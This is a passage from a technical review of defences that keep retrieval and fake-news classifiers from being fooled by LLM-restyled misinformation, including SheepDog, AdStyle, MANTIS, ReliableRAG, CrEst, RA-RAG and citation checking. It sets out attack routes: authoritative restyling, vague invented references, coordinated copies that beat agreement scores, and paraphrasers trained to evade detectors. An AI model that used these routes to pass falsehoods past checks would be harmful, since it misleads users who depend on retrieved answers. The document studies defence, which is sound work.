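The table shows macro-F1 as a percentage when the false test articles imitate CNN and the true ones imitate the *National Enquirer*. Each of the two middle rows shows the result with one part of the method left out.

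| Classifier | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 76.2 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| SheepDog without rewrites | 76.7 | 71.0 | 53.3 |
| SheepDog without reasons | 80.7 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| SheepDog | 81.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the rewrites, and the reasons add less than one point. On LUN, restyling lowers the score by 7 points instead of 30. On PolitiFact it still lowers the score by 7 points, compared with 11 for ordinary RoBERTa, so about two thirds of the drop remains.

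Much of the gain on LUN seems to come from true articles in a tabloid style. When the true articles imitated *The Sun* instead of the *Enquirer*, RoBERTa's score rose by 16 points but SheepDog's by only 2. Learning to accept true articles in a sensational style makes a classifier fairer, but it doesn't help the classifier detect false articles written in a sober one.

When the only lurid rewrites in its training data were sensational, SheepDog scored about 86% on LUN, compared with about 77% when they were emotional. Sensational prose is probably closer to the tabloid style in the test, so SheepDog may have succeeded partly because it was trained on text similar to the attack.

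Tahmasebi and colleagues report that SheepDog passed 12% of the false PolitiFact articles in their original form and 15% to 22% after restyling, depending on the outlets imitated. The share of true articles it accepted fell from 91% to about 81%. These figures are rough because there were only 45 articles of each kind.

### Searching for the most confusing rewrites

A classifier could memorise SheepDog's four tones. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, therefore let a language model search for new ones. Their method, AdStyle, runs for ten rounds, each with four steps:

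1. GPT-3.5 receives earlier restyling instructions, with a score for how much each one confused the classifier, and proposes 30 new instructions.
2. It applies each instruction to 30 training articles, and the software measures the classifier's AUC on the results.
3. The software selects three instructions that confuse the classifier, preserve the meaning and differ from one another.
4. GPT-3.5 applies the three to the whole training set, and the classifier trains on the originals and rewrites together, with their original labels.

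Maximum confusion here means an AUC of 0.5, where the classifier ranks true and false articles at random. In step 3, each instruction *c* gets the weight

$$a_c = 1 - 1.8\,|\text{AUC}_c - 0.5|$$

An AUC of 0.55 gives a weight of 0.91, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 0.28. The software multiplies this weight by a second one, based on how many rewrites GPT-3.5 classifies as equivalent in meaning to their originals. To keep the selection varied, it also measures the direction in which each instruction moves the articles' vectors and favours instructions whose directions differ.

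An AUC of 0.2 gets a weight of only 0.46, although the classifier would rank the false article above the true one 80% of the time. Park and colleagues avoid rewriting instructions that produce such a low AUC because they suspect that a rewrite that reverses the classifier's verdicts has also changed the content. They may often be right, but a style that reliably reversed the ranking without changing the claims would be the most dangerous one for a retrieval system.

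The next table gives the AUC averaged over four test sets, which imitate CNN, *The New York Times*, *The Sun* and the *National Enquirer*. Constraint is a set of social media posts about COVID-19.

| Training | PolitiFact, 10% of training data | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.611 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 0.874 |
| SheepDog | 0.653 | 0.901 | 0.867 | 0.963 |
| AdStyle | 0.783 | 0.940 | 0.872 | 0.972 |

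AdStyle helps most when training data is scarce. Its advantage depends on the feedback in step 1. Without the scores of earlier instructions, its average on PolitiFact fell to 0.883, below SheepDog's. Choosing three of the proposed instructions at random lowered the average by only about 0.01.

The search led to macabre, chaotic and absurd tones. Texts written in them had an average perplexity of 9.05 under the classifier's language model, compared with 4.26 for SheepDog's rewrites. Training on this strange prose still improved results on ordinary news styles, although CNN's style remained the hardest for AdStyle, which scored 0.917 on it and at least 0.944 on the other three.

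This test is easier than the one by Wu and colleagues because each test set applies one style to both true and false articles, so style neither helps the classifier nor points to the wrong answer. AUC also stays the same when restyling raises the scores of true and false passages equally. For example, if a true passage rises from 0.7 to 0.95 and a false one from 0.3 to 0.55, AUC doesn't reflect that the false passage now clears a threshold of 0.5.

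*MANTIS* (2026) makes the search specific to each article. GPT-5-mini first writes six versions of every training article, in a mainstream or tabloid style, with neutral or heightened emotion, and framed either to inform the public or to attract attention. At each training step, the software finds the version $v^\star$ with the highest loss and trains on it together with the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\ell(x, y) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell(v^\star, y), \qquad v^\star = \arg\max_{v}\,\ell(v, y)$$

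Its tests rewrite articles in three ways, giving false ones a sober style and true ones a lurid style. The table shows how many of the originally correct verdicts became wrong after at least one of these rewrites.

| Classifier | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| SheepDog | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, trained on originals only | 11.8% | 9.1% |
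| LLaMA-3.1-8B, originals and random rewrites | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, originals and worst rewrites (MANTIS) | 7.5% | 5.1% |

The worst-case rewrites clearly help, but on both datasets more than half of MANTIS's improvement over ordinary RoBERTa comes from using a far larger model.

### Rewriting before scoring

A defender can also standardise the text instead of changing the training method. Wan and colleagues call their version the shortcut mitigation framework (SMF). A language model rewrites every passage before the classifier trains on it or scores it, either by paraphrasing it, summarising it, or making one chosen feature neutral. If all the rewritten passages have the same tone, the classifier can't use tone to tell true passages from false ones.

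They tested SMF on data in which they tied a feature to the label, then reversed the pairing in the test. The table gives DeBERTa's average percentage accuracy over 16 datasets.

| Injected feature | No defence | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 11.2 | 30.2 | 36.2 | 21.3 |
| Sentiment | 19.2 | 22.7 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Tone | 6.7 | 52.5 | 48.6 | 50.6 |
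| Word choice | 6.4 | 56.9 | 33.6 | 41.5 |
| Author's age | 74.6 | 71.9 | 69.5 | 72.2 |
| Author's gender | 74.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 | 72.8 |

Paraphrasing raised accuracy under tone injection from 6.7% to 52.5%, but random guessing would score about 50%. Removing the misleading cue would raise accuracy to about that level even if the classifier had learned nothing about the content. With ordinary training, DeBERTa scored 80.2%.

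The average of 52.5% could mean either that DeBERTa was choosing at random on nearly all the passages, or that it followed leftover traces of tone on about 35% of them and classified the rest as accurately as it normally does, since 0.65 × 80.2% is about 52%. Under general rewriting, even the best version of SMF reached only 36.2%. That is well below chance, so DeBERTa must still have been following the injected feature in many cases.

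Combining two kinds of rewriting improved accuracy in some cases. On AntiVax, a dataset of vaccine tweets, accuracy under sentiment injection was 44.8% with neutral rewriting alone and 69.2% with both neutral rewriting and a summary. Under general rewriting, neither combination tested exceeded 34.2%.

In the rows for age and gender, where there is no strong shortcut to remove, SMF lowered DeBERTa's scores by between 1.2 and 5.1 points and those of most other classifiers by a few points. Wan and colleagues suspect that the rewriting subtly alters whether a text is true. A summary can also leave out the one detail that made a passage false.

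AdSent, by Tahmasebi and colleagues, applies the same idea to sentiment alone. A language model neutralises each article, and a fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B classifies the result. On the PolitiFact sets with imitated outlets, AdSent's macro-F1 was 84% to 88%, compared with 80% to 82% for SheepDog. It accepted 7% to 9% of the restyled false articles, compared with 16% of the false articles in their original form, but the share of true articles it accepted also fell, from about 96% to around 80%. As with MANTIS, some of the advantage over SheepDog probably comes from the larger model.

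Rewriting every passage before scoring is also slow. In a comparison on Chinese news in *MANTIS*, AdSent needed 14.0 hours of GPU time, while MANTIS, which scores the text directly, needed 0.17. A retrieval system that fetches 200 candidates would have to rewrite all 200 or wait until the reranker had shortened the list.

### Separating content from style inside the classifier

Some methods try to divide the classifier's internal representation into a part for content and a part for style, and use only the content part for the verdict. A common technique adds a second network, *A*, that tries to recover the style label *z* from the content vector *E*(*x*). The encoder *E* and the classifier *C* then minimise

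$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}\bigl(C(E(x)), y\bigr) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}\bigl(A(E(x)), z\bigr)$$

while *A* minimises its own loss. The minus sign rewards the encoder for vectors from which *A* can't recover the style. If the classifier's verdict depends only on such vectors, a change of style should have little effect on it.

This works poorly when style and content are correlated in the training data. If all the sober articles are about medicine and all the lurid ones are about celebrities, *A* can predict the style from the subject, so the encoder has to discard the subject too. The designer must also decide in advance what counts as style.

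Wei and colleagues list two recent examples in their survey. Vu and others separate the meaning of a text from its style, sentiment and credibility cues. Fei and others align the representations of an article and its altered version. The survey gives no results for either.

Two related methods, DISC and CATCH, did little better than ordinary BERT when Wan and colleagues injected tone as a shortcut. Their design didn't stop them from learning a cue that predicted the training labels perfectly. Separation did seem to help once the data had changed. With SMF summaries, CATCH reached 63.1%, the highest of the five trained classifiers.

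Other classifiers use more than surface wording. *FactGuard* (2025) argues that training on rewrites in several styles doesn't fully remove the influence of style, and bases its classifier on the events an article reports. *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos* (2026) presents a detector that combines each caption with neutral, formal and sensational rewrites. Removing the rewrites lowered its accuracy on both test datasets. According to the paper, the rewrites help because a true caption matches the video however it is worded, while a false one matches less consistently. A text-only classifier can't make this comparison because it has no video.

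### What the classifier uses instead

A consistency penalty discourages only features that differ between versions of a text. Take any feature *g* that survives restyling:

$$g(r(x)) = g(x) \quad \text{for every } r \in R$$

The penalty doesn't discourage a classifier from relying on features that stay the same when the style changes, whether those features reflect the truth of the claim or an accident of the dataset. An article's topic and the people it names usually stay the same when its tone changes. If most training articles about a certain politician are false, a classifier can treat the politician's name as a sign of falsehood and still be perfectly consistent across styles.

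SheepDog's results on another dataset suggest that it learned something of this kind. Its accuracy was 93% when it was trained and tested on LUN, but 67% when Tahmasebi and colleagues trained it on PolitiFact and tested it on LUN. Both datasets are mainly about politics, so knowledge of how to recognise a false claim should have carried over better.

SheepDog's stated reasons don't settle the matter either. For the false article about cannabis oil and cancer, it gave "false or misleading information" as the main reason for the original and both restyled versions. That label describes almost any false article, so it adds little to the verdict.

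Bare factual statements are the closest test of how well a detector works without style cues, and the detectors that Wan and colleagues tested did barely better than guessing on them. The Nobel example also uses bare statements. A classifier that ignored style completely would give "Einstein won the first Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in Physics" nearly the same score, unless its encoder had stored the answer.

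### Unfamiliar styles and other rewriters

Classifiers that are robust to the styles of particular outlets are only partly robust to changes of sentiment. When Tahmasebi and colleagues made the true PolitiFact articles negative and the false ones positive, SheepDog's macro-F1 fell from 90% to 78%, and ordinary RoBERTa's fell almost twice as much.

Their neutral rewrites exposed a worse failure. On GossipCop, SheepDog caught 96% of the neutral false articles but accepted only 7% of the neutral true ones, while an ordinary DeBERTa classifier accepted 55%. SheepDog's training had included a neutral tone, so the problem may lie in this rewriter's wording. The tests by Wu and colleagues couldn't have revealed this failure, because all their true articles imitate tabloids. A classifier that rejected every sober rewrite would do well on those tests but would discard most of the good passages in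 a RAG system.

Changing the language model that rewrites the articles usually reduces a classifier's robustness but doesn't eliminate it. Wu and colleagues trained one version of SheepDog on rewrites by LLaMA2-13B and tested it on rewrites by GPT-3.5. It scored 82% on LUN, compared with 86% when GPT-3.5 wrote both sets. When Park and colleagues restyled the PolitiFact test articles with Gemini-Pro instead of GPT-3.5, AdStyle's average AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.912 and SheepDog's fell from 0.901 to 0.890.

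SheepDog did less well against GPT-5-mini, a stronger rewriter. On PolitiFact, the rewrites reversed 16.5% of SheepDog's correct classifications and 17.1% of ordinary RoBERTa's, a difference of less than one article. SheepDog was also less accurate than RoBERTa on the originals and on all three kinds of rewrite. On the much larger GossipCop dataset, it was better than RoBERTa throughout, so it still gave some protection, but two datasets aren't enough to predict the result on a third.

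*MANTIS* also does worse on rewrites unlike those it was trained on. Its macro-F1 on PolitiFact fell from 93.5% on the originals to 90.7% on GPT-5-mini's style rewrites, which resemble the training rewrites, and to between 82.0% and 88.6% on GPT-3.5's imitations of particular outlets.

Using a newer general model does not remove the need for this training. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, prompted without training for the task, correctly classified 81% of the original PolitiFact articles but only 62% to 66% of the rewritten ones.

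An attacker can also rewrite a text more than once. In *MPCG* (2025), a language model rewrote claims over three rounds in the voices of different personas, and the F1 of trained classifiers fell by up to 35.6 points, mostly in the first round. The claims also drifted further from their originals with each round, so changes in meaning may explain some of the drop. The classifiers had no style-robust training. *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026) tested a possible remedy on climate comments by giving RoBERTa each comment's text and a description of its pattern of argument. This version got worse as the rewriting continued, but it held up better than a version given only the text.

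### Attackers who know the defence

The strongest attacks in these studies are those that Park and colleagues ran on PolitiFact. In one, they gave a language model each article's label and used the model to try to make a detector misjudge the article. In another, they used a paraphrasing model that they had trained to mislead a detector.

| Training | Language model told to evade | Trained paraphraser |
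|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.888 | 0.831 |
| SheepDog | 0.930 | 0.900 |
| AdStyle | 0.946 | 0.921 |

These AUC figures are encouraging, but neither attack searches for weaknesses in the finished AdStyle classifier. An informed attacker with enough queries could do that, much as AdStyle does during training, and could continue beyond the defender's ten rounds. Wei and colleagues conclude from their survey that current defences mainly cover attacks defined in advance, and they name robustness in retrieval systems as a remaining challenge.

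### The cost on ordinary text

If style helps to identify true passages in ordinary text, a classifier that ignores it should lose some accuracy. Suppose half the passages in a collection are true, half are false, and none have been restyled. A style cue correctly classifies 80% of each kind, and a content signal, independent of style, correctly classifies 75% of each. The best rule for combining them follows the style cue whenever they disagree, so its accuracy is 80%. Ignoring style lowers accuracy to 75%.

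Now let someone restyle a share *α* of the false passages so that the style cue always calls them true. The accuracy of the style-based rule becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8)(1-\alpha) = 0.8 - 0.4\,\alpha$$

The two classifiers are equally accurate when *α*, the share of false passages written in an authoritative style, is 0.125. When the share is higher, the classifier that ignores style is more accurate. When it is lower, that classifier is less accurate, though a developer may still prefer it because a confident falsehood does more harm than a missing true passage.

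In most published results, training classifiers to ignore style does not worsen their performance on the original articles. Wu and colleagues report that SheepDog's macro-F1 on these articles was about 1 point higher than RoBERTa's on PolitiFact, 2 points higher on GossipCop and 11 points higher on LUN. AdStyle raised the AUC on the original PolitiFact articles from 0.936 to 0.946. The rewrites also serve as extra training data, which matters for a dataset as small as PolitiFact. And the style cues a classifier learns in training may not predict credibility even in ordinary test articles, in which case ignoring them does no harm.

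The later comparison in *MANTIS* is less favourable to SheepDog. It scored 2 points lower than RoBERTa on the original PolitiFact articles, a difference of about two articles out of 90, and 2 points higher on GossipCop.

The weight given to the original articles in training clearly affects performance. MANTIS gives them 71% to 75% of the total loss. A version trained only on the worst rewrites scored 4.3 points lower on the original PolitiFact articles and 3.4 points lower on the original GossipCop articles. It was also more easily misled by restyled articles.

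### References and statistics

Researchers tested all these methods on changes of tone, sentiment, vocabulary, framing or outlet, or on general paraphrases and summaries. No test measured the effect of adding an invented reference or statistic. Rewrites in CNN's style may occasionally have added an attribution, but the researchers didn't count these or test them separately. The rewriting instructions in *MANTIS* forbid adding any fact, source or quotation.

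Researchers define restyling as a rewrite that keeps an article's claims, so that the article also keeps its label. This rules out adding invented references, because "a 1998 review of 412 documents confirms" is a new claim. A false passage stays false with this addition, but a true passage becomes partly false, so its two versions should no longer get the same score. Genuine references can also be evidence, which a classifier trained to ignore all references would lose.

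Some of the defences may even make an invented reference more effective. A summary meant to keep only the facts would probably keep the 1998 review, because it looks like a fact. SheepDog learns to treat a lack of credible sources as one sign that an article is false, and a fabricated source could remove that sign.

Training a classifier on varied tones may still leave it vulnerable to other features of an authoritative style. In the toy model, suppose this training reduces the weight of neutral tone from 1.0 to 0.1 but leaves references at 1.2 and statistics at 0.8. The scholarly Nobel passage's score then falls from 0.82 to 0.65, which is still above a threshold of 0.5.

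## Checking the content behind the style

A developer can test what a passage says instead of training a classifier to ignore its style. An estimator can score each claim separately, compare the passage with others, or look up its references and figures. Each check makes some of the disguise useless, but a forger can still try other ways to fool the estimator.

### Scoring claims one at a time

*ReliableRAG* separates claims from their wording before scoring them:

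1. A language model extracts triples from each document. A triple is a claim reduced to a subject, a predicate and an object.
2. A second model, the evaluator, considers whether the subject and object exist and whether the stated relation holds, then rates the triple from 0 to 10.
3. When a question arrives, the software ranks the triples by relevance and credibility.
4. A third model links the best triples into chains until it has enough to answer.
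5. The answering model receives either the bare triples or the documents they came from.

Both versions of the Nobel claim reduce to roughly the same triple: (Albert Einstein, was the first recipient of, the Nobel Prize in Physics). The triple leaves out the even tone and long sentences, so they no longer make the claim seem more credible. The invented 1998 review might become another triple, which the evaluator would rate separately.

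Extracting triples from a document doesn't remove all of its presentation. A false document in the paper's case study claims that, contrary to popular belief, a deal between Walt Disney and the University of Oregon concerned Mickey Mouse, not Donald Duck. The resulting triple has "popular misconception" as its predicate and "Mickey Mouse's Legacy in Animation Education", apparently the document's title, as its subject. The extractor treats titles as entities by design, so a forger can put a scholarly title into the triples.

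The ranking in step 3 uses

$$R = \alpha\,\Phi + (1-\alpha)\,\eta$$

where Φ is the triple's similarity to the question, *η* is its credibility, and *α* is 0.4. Suppose a false triple has a similarity of 0.9 and a true one 0.6, with credibility rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the evaluator recognises the falsehood and gives the two triples 0.2 and 0.9, the true one wins by 0.78 to 0.48. If it knows nothing about the subject and gives both 0.7, the false one wins by 0.78 to 0.66.

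Like other prompted scorers, the evaluator relies only on its own memory. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, object to this way of scoring credibility because retrieval is meant to supply knowledge that the model lacks.

The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama3-8B when one document per question was false. Ideal scores are assigned as in the CrAM tests.

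| Method | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Document scores in the prompt, model-generated | 38.5 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| ReliableRAG triples, model-generated scores | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| Document scores in the prompt, ideal | 48.4 | 30.7 | 20.1 |
| ReliableRAG triples, ideal scores | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |

With model-generated scores, the triples beat the simpler method by 2 to 7 points, but the evaluator's errors lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points. When the answering model received the source documents instead of the triples, accuracy on HotPotQA fell to 32.3%, below that of the simpler method, probably because the full documents brought back some of the false text.

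GLM-4-Flash, the evaluator, had an AUC of only 0.67 for triples, compared with 0.86 for whole documents. This partly reflects the labels, which depend on the document a triple came from. A false document also contains true statements. If a share *t* of its triples are true, even a perfect evaluator would have an AUC of only

$$(1-t) + \tfrac{1}{2}t = 1 - \tfrac{t}{2}$$

which is 0.67 when *t* is about two thirds. The lower AUC could also mean that GLM-4-Flash had been using the style of the full documents, which the triples mostly lack. The published figures can't separate the two explanations.

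### Agreement between passages

An estimator can also compare the retrieved passages with one another. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, assume that credible passages tend to resemble other credible passages. Embedding models turn each passage *i* into a vector $\lambda_i$, and the passage's score depends on how far this is from the vector $\lambda^*$ of an imagined true document:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{e_i}, \qquad e_i = \mathbb{E}\,\|\lambda_i - \lambda^*\|^2$$

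Nobody has the true document. But if the passages deviate from it independently, the expected squared distance between two passages, $\delta_{ij}$, equals $e_i + e_j$. Three passages give three such equations, and solving them gives

$$e_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\delta_{ij} + \delta_{ik} - \delta_{jk})$$

Suppose two true passages are at a squared distance of 2 from each other, and a false one is at a squared distance of 5 from both. The true passages each have an *e* of ½(2 + 5 − 5) = 1 and the false one has ½(5 + 5 − 2) = 4, so the scores are 1, 1 and 0.25. If the two similar passages are false and the third is true, the false ones score 1 each and the true one scores 0.25.

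Copying makes this worse because copies don't deviate independently. Two identical false passages have a squared distance of 0, so in a set of three, their *e* is 0 and their score is infinite.

Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable, but they cite a 2016 study of search results as evidence that this is rare. How often it happens depends on the collection. If each of five passages has an independent 20% chance of being false, most will be false about 6% of the time. If the chance is 40%, this rises to about 32%. For disputed health questions, the chance that a passage is false may be closer to 40% than to 20%.

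CrEst can write the scores into the prompt or, like CrAM, use them to scale attention. In the prompt version, the language model answers once with each embedding model's scores, and CrEst keeps the answer most similar to the others. The table shows how often the output contained the correct answer.

| Model and question set | No scores | Scores in prompt | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 43.0% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
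| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 59.7% | 64.3% | 61.4% |
| Mistral Nemo, HotpotQA | 45.6% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Mistral Nemo, Natural Questions | 55.8% | 65.9% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 7B, HotpotQA | 26.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 7B, Natural Questions | 42.7% | 73.8% | 45.6% |

These tests used ordinary retrieved documents, many of which were probably unhelpful rather than false. Choosing among several answers may also account for some of the gain attributed to putting scores in the prompt.

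In a separate test on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the team replaced the correct answer with another word of the same kind in 20% to 80% of the documents. When few documents were corrupted, the genuine ones were clearly closer together than the corrupted ones, but the difference shrank as more were corrupted.

An agreement score compares a passage's claims with those of other passages, so a lone falsehood gains nothing from being written in a more scholarly style. A forger can respond by planting several copies of the falsehood, or by copying a true passage and changing one name. The score also penalises a correct passage that contradicts a common error. In 1956, it would have penalised Tjio and Levan's correct count of 46 human chromosomes because textbooks said 48.

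### Giving sources a track record

RA-RAG, the method by Hwang and colleagues, gives more weight to sources that have been right before. It asks a language model the same set of test questions about each source's documents separately. At first every source has one vote. A source's estimated reliability $w_i$ is the share of its answers that match the winning answers, leaving out questions it can't answer. With *N* sources, its new weight is

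$$v_i = N w_i - 1$$

The software repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle. Nobody has to check the facts by hand.

One example question is when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returned. Of six sources, two gave November 2018, one correctly gave November 2017, and three had no answer. A simple majority vote would result in 2018. RA-RAG instead weights each source by its estimated reliability. The two sources for 2018 had reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, which give weights of 0.56 and 0.92, while the source for 2017 had a reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so RA-RAG returns 2017.

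In simulations with nine sources, some were right 90% of the time and the others 10%. RA-RAG lost little accuracy as the number of bad sources rose to seven, whereas simple majority voting became much less accurate once there were more than four. The bad sources probably did not all give the same wrong answers. If a majority of sources coordinated on the same wrong answers, they would win the first vote and receive the highest weights.

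The estimates were also fairly close on real sources. Hwang and colleagues used Google News and GPT-4o-mini to check claims by two politicians and an account on X.

| Source | Estimated reliability | Share of claims actually true |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| User A on X | 0.660 | 0.738 |

The politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, so some of the retrieved news may have reported the verdicts.

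With this method, polishing a passage does little for a source with a poor record. The method is weakest when a reliable source makes a mistake or loses control of its account. Hwang and colleagues also note that specialised topics have too few sources for cross-checking. Unlike a text-only estimator, the method requires a record of where each passage came from.

### Contradictions and search rank

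*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) checks documents for contradictions instead of similarity. A language model answers the question from each document separately. A smaller model then tests every pair of answers for contradiction, and the software finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents, so in the paper's five-document example it chooses {1, 2, 3} over {1, 2, 5}.

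If an attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the contradiction detector makes few enough errors, the method's chance of selecting any malicious document provably falls rapidly toward zero as the number of documents grows. With a perfect detector, the method is guaranteed to select all the genuine documents and no others whenever the genuine ones are a majority.

The guarantee requires the detector to have a low false-alarm rate. For *m* genuine documents, the chance that it wrongly finds a contradiction between two of them must be below 0.5/*m*, or about 6% for eight documents. Shen and colleagues' detector is 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on one designed to be difficult. If its false-alarm rate here were 9%, the guarantee would cover at most five genuine documents. The method may still work well in practice.

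Search rank makes the attack harder only if rank is hard to manipulate. Shen and colleagues argue that rank is hard to manipulate on web search engines, whose operators have fought manipulation for more than two decades. A company's private index usually lacks those defences, so a false passage can rank highly just by matching the question.

A contradiction test also can't remove a falsehood that no other passage disputes. When bixonimania was new, nothing else in an index would have mentioned it, let alone denied that it existed.

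### Checking references

References are easier to check than most claims because many point to something a system can look up. Courts have become a testing ground for tools that check citations, since lawyers and people representing themselves have submitted more than 1,000 filings with fabricated ones. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a benchmark of 1,300 short legal texts, most of them excerpts from real appeal briefs written before 2022. They planted errors in half of these excerpts. The benchmark also includes 300 court decision summaries written by language models, and most of these summaries were wrong.

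The models had access to the web and to CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, with a limit of 30 steps per text. The table shows the percentage of errors that three of the systems found.

| Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| Case name and citation don't match | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.8 |
| Wrong page number | 52.8 | 18.9 | 3.6 |
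| Altered quotation | 95.2 | 78.6 | 71.7 |
| Case does not support the claim | 83.2 | 60.3 | 66.4 |

The perfect scores in the first row come from an easy test. The planted citations named law report series that don't exist, so a model could notice the error without searching. Mismatched names are a better test, because the name and the citation each belonged to a real case.

Looking things up raised GPT-5's overall detection rate from 58% to 84%. But only 41% of the passages it flagged contained an error, compared with 76% for Claude Code, which found fewer errors. For both, a larger share of flags would be false alarms in ordinary documents, where errors are much rarer.

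Incomplete databases cause some false alarms. The test texts contained 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup couldn't find. Gemini flagged 66% of them as false, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code about 11%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of them through other searches and left another 33 undecided. A credibility estimator would need a similar "undecided" result, or it would mark down true passages for citing obscure work.

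Citation checking makes a fabricated reference risky, so a forger is safer with a vague one, such as "a 1998 review of 412 documents." It has no author or title, so failing to find the review doesn't prove that it doesn't exist. A forger can also cite real work that is wrong. If a forger wrote that humans have 48 chromosomes and cited Painter's 1923 study, the passage would pass every check in the table.

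### Checking statistics

The GRIM test uses simple arithmetic to find reported averages that are impossible. If 20 people answer a question on a scale of whole numbers, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is wrong. Programs such as statcheck recompute p-values from the other figures reported with them. For example, a *z* statistic of 1.5 gives a two-sided p-value of 0.13, so a passage that reports a p-value of 0.01 for it is inconsistent.

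A program does these calculations the same way every time, whereas the language models that Pradhan and Goley tested often missed impossible statistics even when given a claim in isolation. But the program has to find the right numbers in the text, and many passages don't include enough of them.

The GRIM test also loses power as samples grow. In a sample of *n* people, with *n* below 100, an invented average with two decimals has about an *n* in 100 chance of being possible. Four out of five invented averages would therefore fail with 20 people, but none would with 100 or more. The count of 412 documents in the Nobel passage can't fail any arithmetic check, because no other figure in the passage has to agree with it. A forger who runs the same calculations can also choose figures that pass.

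Consistent figures may still be weak evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models real results from related biology experiments and asked how likely a new hypothesis was to be true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones about three quarters of the time, but their probabilities were no more accurate overall than always answering 50%.

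### When the reference record has gaps

Content checks depend on the records they consult. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when a record is incomplete. They used the numbered documents that define internet standards. The publisher of these documents records when a new one replaces an old one. Language models acting as judges had to decide whether an answer cited a document still in force. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, with any explicit statement of the replacement removed from the text.

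With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as current. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | "No replacement recorded" | Record labelled unverified | Warning that record is incomplete |
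|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with none, even though it still had the documents. In most of the missed cases, the judge approved the answer without comment. The wording "no replacement recorded" was literally true, but the judges still caught far fewer cases with it than without a record. A second random set of deletions produced a similar drop.

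A warning restored most of the lost detections for three judges, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant. The warning also brought back false alarms. Without a record, GPT-5.5 wrongly labeled 8 of 48 valid documents as replaced. With the record it mislabeled none, and with the warning added it mislabeled 8 again. The judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing one against the other.

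It is unclear why the judges deferred to the record. Trusting an official-looking record is reasonable when nothing suggests it has gaps. In a further test, the researchers let judges report a conflict between the record and the texts. Gemini reported one for 14 of the 24 citations, and the other judges rarely or never did.

The same problem could affect a credibility estimator that checks a list of retracted papers. If the *Cureus* article on bixonimania were missing from the list, the estimator might count that as evidence that the article was sound. Nobody has tested this. Internet standards are also an unusual case, because a new version often repeats much of the old one's abstract.

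### What checking costs

A trained classifier reads each passage once. Most content checks take more work, though some of it can happen before anyone asks a question.

| Method | Work for ten passages | Before the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Ten runs of a small model | Yes |
| ReliableRAG | Ten extractions and one rating per triple, then chain-building | All but the chain-building |
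| CrEst | Ten vectors per embedding model, then comparisons | Only the vectors |
| ReliabilityRAG | Ten separate answers, 45 comparisons and a final answer | No |
| Citation checking with GPT-5 | About 150 steps | Yes |

GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps to check each excerpt used by Liu and colleagues, and the typical excerpt had only two citations. It reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the texts, and just over half of its runs included redundant searches. At the same rate, checking 200 candidate passages would take about 3,000 steps, assuming they resemble those excerpts.

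When RA-RAG has 1,000 sources, querying all of them takes 1,000 model calls and costs about 9.6 cents per question at GPT-4o-mini's prices. Stopping after the four most reliable sources with relevant documents takes about nine calls and costs less than a tenth of a cent. Accuracy falls only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

It is safer to check the passages that the answer depends on most, whatever their style score, than to check only those that the classifier scores badly. Filtering by score would save computation, but false passages in a scholarly style would score well and go unchecked. A system that searches the open web has to run these checks while the user waits, because it can't check pages in advance.
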